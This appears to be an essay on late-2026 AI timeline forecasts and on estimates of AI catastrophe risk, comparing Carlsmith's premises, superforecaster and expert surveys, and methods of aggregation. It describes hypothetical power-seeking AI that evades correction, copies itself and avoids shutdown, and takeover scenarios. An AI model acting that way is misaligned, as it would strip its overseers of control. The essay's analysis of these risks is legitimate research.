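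By August the grade was 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and averaging method. The largest miss was the public's concern about AI. A reader suggested dropping that measure, since public opinion doesn't affect the pace of AI progress. Choices like this shift the grade by several points, so the grade is a loose check on the dates. Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

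### November 2026

In November METR reported on three months of work inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their previous forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%.

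On this measure, reality was now five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters moved to a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They used several methods to forecast when it would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in *research taste*, or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
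| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

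All the authors now thought the milestone would probably come in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The simple extrapolations deserve more trust here than the filtered model. The filter keeps the rare runs in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, but METR's own range implies a multiplier of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 if 80% of the acceleration on a log scale comes from AI. Allowing for this uncertainty would keep more of the slower runs and move the date later. Adding a condition that the speed-up was 1.2 in May also made the forecast slower. And if the model was badly wrong in August, its surviving runs may be wrong too. A search for the cause of the error reached no firm conclusion.

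### A date moved for unknown errors

The 2025 model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028. Lifland expected the model to have mistakes he couldn't yet identify, so he moved his own median to 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked closer to correct. He also moved his new forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less, because he and others had tested the new model better.

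This adjustment was purely speculative, and Lifland could name no specific cause for it. It looks successful because he graded it in August against his own newer forecast, as no superhuman coder had yet arrived. Three months later, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a harder milestone that presumably requires superhuman coding. If the November forecast is right, the coder will arrive before the model's original date of December 2028, and moving the date to 2030 made the forecast worse.

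The case gives almost no evidence in either direction until the milestone arrives, and even then it will be one case. It does raise a doubt about the direction of such adjustments, because an undiscovered error could make a forecast too early or too late. That is a reason to widen the range of dates, but moving the median later needs a further reason. Planners usually overlook delays, but recent AI forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Nearly everyone, including Todd, expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

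The revisions also went in the same direction suspiciously often. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Some agreement is natural, since the forecasters all saw the same new models, but the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many were late to update. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, when the company had been describing its own acceleration for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

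### The debate in autumn 2026

In September the technologist Ramez Naam made the skeptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*. The main change of mind, however, was toward an earlier arrival. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this on METR's report and on AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer or a person can check the answer.

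A reader who used AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel largely accepted the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. His forecast depends on AI first becoming good at AI research and then acquiring the missing abilities. The evidence from inside Anthropic bears mostly on the first step.

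AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a shorter forecast in an interview with Patel, putting a 1 in 3 chance on superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down.

In a debate on November 27 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil explained that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over a *software-only singularity*. This is a process in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computers and data, until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least four, and they disagree about something that has no past cases. METR measured a speed-up at one company while its computing power was still growing. That supports the claim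 that AI helps AI research, but it can't show how far the process would go on a fixed stock of computers.

Erdil's forecast has also moved much earlier. He and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a 2025 podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where they compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which they argued needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, about 15 years earlier than the title implied. He is still the skeptic in the debate, but his date is ten years earlier than the median that LEAP's experts gave in the spring on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. It also implies better than even odds by 2043, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated a 0.4% chance of a similar milestone by then.

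Patel summarized the dispute as a disagreement over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. The result will favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if it happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. But Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that AI companies don't substantially slow down, and he is urging them to slow down. If they agree, 2029 could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and we would learn very little about who was right.

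## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

A forecast of when AI will outperform every human covers only part of the danger, because such AI could arrive in 2028 and still do little harm. Forecasters disagree much more about how much harm it would do. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the warning raised questions about *p(doom)*, the insiders' name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers. The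 article also restated the 10% as a forecast for 2030, although the decade runs to 2036.

Forecasters also mean different things by doom. Some forecast human extinction. Others forecast an *existential catastrophe*, which also includes outcomes in which people survive but lose most of humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent loss of control to AI. Some surveys cover events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. A person could reasonably give these three outcomes very different probabilities.

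### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The table gives his probabilities and the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023.

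| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
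| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number but measured none of them. He put the third premise below 50% partly because developers would have fifty years to learn to make such systems safe and testing would reveal many problems before release. He doubted the fourth because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

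When Carlsmith used low and then high probabilities for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. A modest error shared by all six premises also changes the total considerably. Multiplying the odds of each premise by 1.5 raises the total from 5% to 11%, and dividing them by 1.5 lowers it to 2%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives only the new total.

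He also made some speculative adjustments that the table doesn't show. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and he knew that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about AI. He wrote that he had tried to allow for both "hazily" in the probabilities. In the other direction, he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

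### The same argument with fewer steps

Carlsmith knew of the multiple-stage fallacy, so he rewrote the argument with three premises. He assigned a 65% probability to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 4.6%. He then restated the argument as a case for survival and got a probability of about 95%.

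These versions agree partly because he had tried to make all his probabilities consistent, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. Other people's shorter chains are a better test. Nate Soares reviewed the argument and used three steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought it was survival that needed many things to go right. Kokotajlo's figures for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

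Carlsmith anticipated this kind of criticism. He argued that a forecaster who skips the steps can overlook how many things the conclusion requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He accepted that multiplying his premises' probabilities gave a lower limit on the risk, but thought the premises covered most of his uncertainty.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave their own estimates, which ranged from about 1 in 5 million (Thorstad) to 77% (Soares), with a median of about 3%. Thorstad's estimate depends mostly on the 0.1% he gave the third premise and the 0.5% he gave the fifth. The reviewers disagreed even about whether APS systems would be feasible by 2070, giving probabilities from 10% to over 99%.

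Open Philanthropy also agreed to pay the company Good Judgment $231,000 for superforecasters to review the report. The superforecasters first forecast separately, then discussed the questions online and made final forecasts in May 2023. They considered the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, so their probability of all three being true was twice his. They considered the last three much less likely, and the product of those three probabilities was a twenty-fifth of his.

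The premise about the loss of human power lowered the product most, by a factor of eight, because the superforecasters' median was 5% and Carlsmith's estimate was 40%. The fourth and sixth premises each lowered it by a factor of about 2.5. Carlsmith saw the sixth as largely an ethical question, so he thought he had less reason to defer to forecasters on it. When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises.

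Developments since then have made the first two premises look nearly certain. Raising both to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9% for Carlsmith and 0.3% for the superforecasters, so faster progress in AI has barely reduced their disagreement. The third premise may also need revising, because developers won't have the fifty years Carlsmith was counting on if APS systems arrive before 2030.

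Very costly disasters are a possible reference class for the crucial fifth step. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and neither it nor any other disaster has permanently ended human control. If a forecaster counted 18 such disasters with no permanent loss of power, Laplace's rule would give 5%, the superforecasters' figure. Carlsmith objects that, unlike a nuclear leak, an AI system that seeks power would try to avoid the people cleaning it up. That difference justifies an adjustment, but a forecaster can't estimate its size from past disasters.

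Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far their skill extended to questions decades ahead. But he acknowledged that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6% in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bates surveyed people about the steps of a similar argument and combined their answers into many artificial forecasts. More than half of these forecasts were under 3%, and Bates considered their spread more informative than any single number.

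The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, found by averaging the forecasts' log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%. A commenter explained why the choice matters using a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. If you think your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, your overall chance is 25%, so you should expect to gain $5. The geometric mean of odds is 9%, and if you used that instead, you would turn down a good bet.

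Bates answered that the geometric mean is a sensible way to pool the views of equally well-informed people, and that the full range mattered more than either average. The first point has some merit, because pooling forecasters is a different task from averaging over your own uncertainty. But the range can mislead too. A 10% risk could combine a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% with a 10% chance that it is 99.1%. We would then probably live in a low-risk world, but the overall probability of catastrophe would still be 10%.

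Carlsmith's reviewers show how much the method of combining matters. Nine of them gave figures for all six premises, and five reasonable methods give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds of the nine products | 1.3% |
| Median of the nine products | 3.5% |
| Average each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Take the median of each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Average the nine products | 11.2% |

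Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities and then averaging the products gives an estimate twice as high as averaging each premise first, because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. The geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme answers, and leaving out Thorstad's raises it from 1.3% to 5%.

### Starting from a low base rate

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a skeptic can start with a probability close to zero and doubt any argument that needs several steps to raise it much.

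However, a count of zero catastrophes doesn't determine how low the starting number should be. After n harmless technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/(n+2) chance of causing a catastrophe. That is 8% with Manheim's eleven, and getting down to 0.12% would take about 830 technologies. Most people would reject 8% for the next big invention because killing everyone is hard, but that judgment doesn't come from the count. Past survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be around to record an extinction.

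In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, emphasize the spread within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave at least 12% and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields.

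The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk depends partly on their 2022 view that AGI or transformative AI was unlikely to arrive by 2070. When they assumed it would arrive by then, their estimate more than quadrupled, to over 1.5%. The higher figure is more relevant for anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070 but otherwise shares their views.

The experts' estimate has problems too. In a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in these risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates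 for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, which would push their estimates for every step of a long argument in the same direction.

In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on events with a fair chance of happening, so those records are little evidence of whether they can tell a 0.4% risk from a 0.04% risk.

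### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two groups disagree because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. The study included 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

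| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates.

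One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. In its example of a relatively informative question, a concerned person at 25% might have a one-in-five chance of seeing news that cut their estimate to 6%, and would otherwise rise to 30%. A skeptic at 1% might have a one-in-five chance of seeing news that raised theirs to 3.4%, and would otherwise fall to 0.4%. The two would remain far apart whatever the answer.

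Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the skeptics gave 30%.

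The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion didn't persuade either group to adopt the other's reference class.

### Forecasts from 2026

In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts on the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would directly cause an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The experts gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption,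 and September forecasts from four leading AI models.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the experts' estimates, going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. The gap between 0.12% and 20% in the 2023 project is much larger, a factor of about 200 in odds. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement about its danger.

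AI models match superforecasters on short-run questions, so their higher forecasts for 2050, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, deserve some weight. But those short-run questions involve prices, statistics and news, and the models learned about AI risk from the same essays as everyone else. If those essays gave the models a shared bias, taking the median of their forecasts won't remove it.

LEAP also included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. So superforecasters expect serious accidents but think much larger ones are unlikely. The median answers of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument imply about a 10% chance that AI systems seeking power will do over $1 trillion of damage by 2070. LEAP's median expert and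 median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June, after the survey had closed, the US suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count for the question, because Anthropic had already released them, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

### A five-stage argument for 2.6%

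A dispute in 2026 concerned a chain of probabilities with a low total. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and listed five ways that humanity might escape catastrophe, giving each a probability that assumed the previous ones had failed.

| Escape | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% |
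| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| Better safety methods make them safe | 70% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% |
| They can't kill or overpower everyone | 20% |

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the blogger of committing the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already answered that each stage was explicitly conditional on the others failing, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

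Harms thought that calling the probabilities "conditional" wasn't enough, and the arithmetic supports him. If ordinary training has failed, AI is probably harder to make safe than the blogger expected, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Companies and governments are also more likely to miss a warning from a near miss or react badly to it. Lowering the chances of success for better methods and for the response to a near miss from 70% and 60% to 40% each raises the total risk to 7.8%. Harms also pointed to routes outside the list, such as people using an obedient AI to kill. The blogger had separately estimated the risk from misuse at 8%, three times the figure for the whole chain.

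He also objected to taking an outside view of each stage separately. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for an unfamiliar year, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. By that stage the forecaster is relying on a detailed scenario and has no past cases to count. Both men nevertheless considered the danger serious, and the blogger called a 2.6% risk insane.

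### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a number to a skeptic by counting similar cases or by using a trusted model. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There are no similar cases or trusted models for extinction from AI, so the estimates are guesses. They argue that a government owes people a better explanation than a guess if it wants to restrict their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models.

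They argue that a good track record can't make the estimates reliable, because exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better one reliably by Brier score.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in their skill. If they answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if all of them concern events rarer than 1%. A long-running panel could answer 800 questions. It would still test only ordinary rare events, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill on those may not carry over to AI.

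They also think scoring raises estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure whether the probability is one in a million or 1% does best to answer near the top of that range. But this isn't a distortion if the forecaster finds both values plausible, because with equal weight on each, the correct probability is about 0.5%.

Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Another reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

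In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero. They put catastrophic AI misalignment in that category but not nuclear war, because research is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about it. The AI Futures Project answered that the distinction doesn't hold up, because forecasters also start from a base rate and argue about adjustments when they estimate the risk of nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%.

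The project's other argument concerns COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, "growthers", who extended the virus's exponential growth, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were rare. The growthers were right. The project chose this single example after the fact, and it concedes that other scares came to nothing. Extending a trend was more accurate than relying on a base rate in this case, but nobody has a trend line for AI takeovers. The more general point, that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety, is stronger.

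A risk estimate between 0.1% and 20% can't justify an expensive restriction by itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for reasons. But the case for some policies doesn't depend on where the risk falls in that range. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that even a 1% risk was high, and another thought the response should be the same at 1% as at 25%.

### How the evidence on adjustment applies to each side

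The concerned forecasters are more vulnerable to the problems of a long list of guesses. They rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. Many of them also work among colleagues who agree with them, so their errors are probably in the same direction. Carlsmith's chain of probabilities is especially sensitive to a shared error, as the jump from 5% to 11% shows.

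The skeptics are more likely to make the mistake of staying too close to a base rate, as superforecasters did year after year when predicting AI benchmarks. Superforecasters' success in tournaments came from questions with many similar past cases, and the best long-run evidence gives them only partial support. In Tetlock's 25-year study, knowledge of the specific case improved forecasts about nuclear weapons much more than forecasts about borders, and nobody knows which of the two AI catastrophe is more like.

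Even with smaller adjustments, the estimate depends on where the forecaster starts. A forecaster who starts from the skeptics' 0.12% and moves 18% to 41% of the way to the concerned group's 20%, measured in log-odds, gets 0.3% to 1.1%. One who starts from 20% and moves the same fractions of the way to 0.12% gets 2.7% to 8.7%. The 18% figure suited eight noisy guesses with correlated errors, and the 41% figure suited eight with independent errors. The first forecaster needs a reason to group AI with technologies that people have always managed to control, and the second needs to defend the smarter-species comparison.
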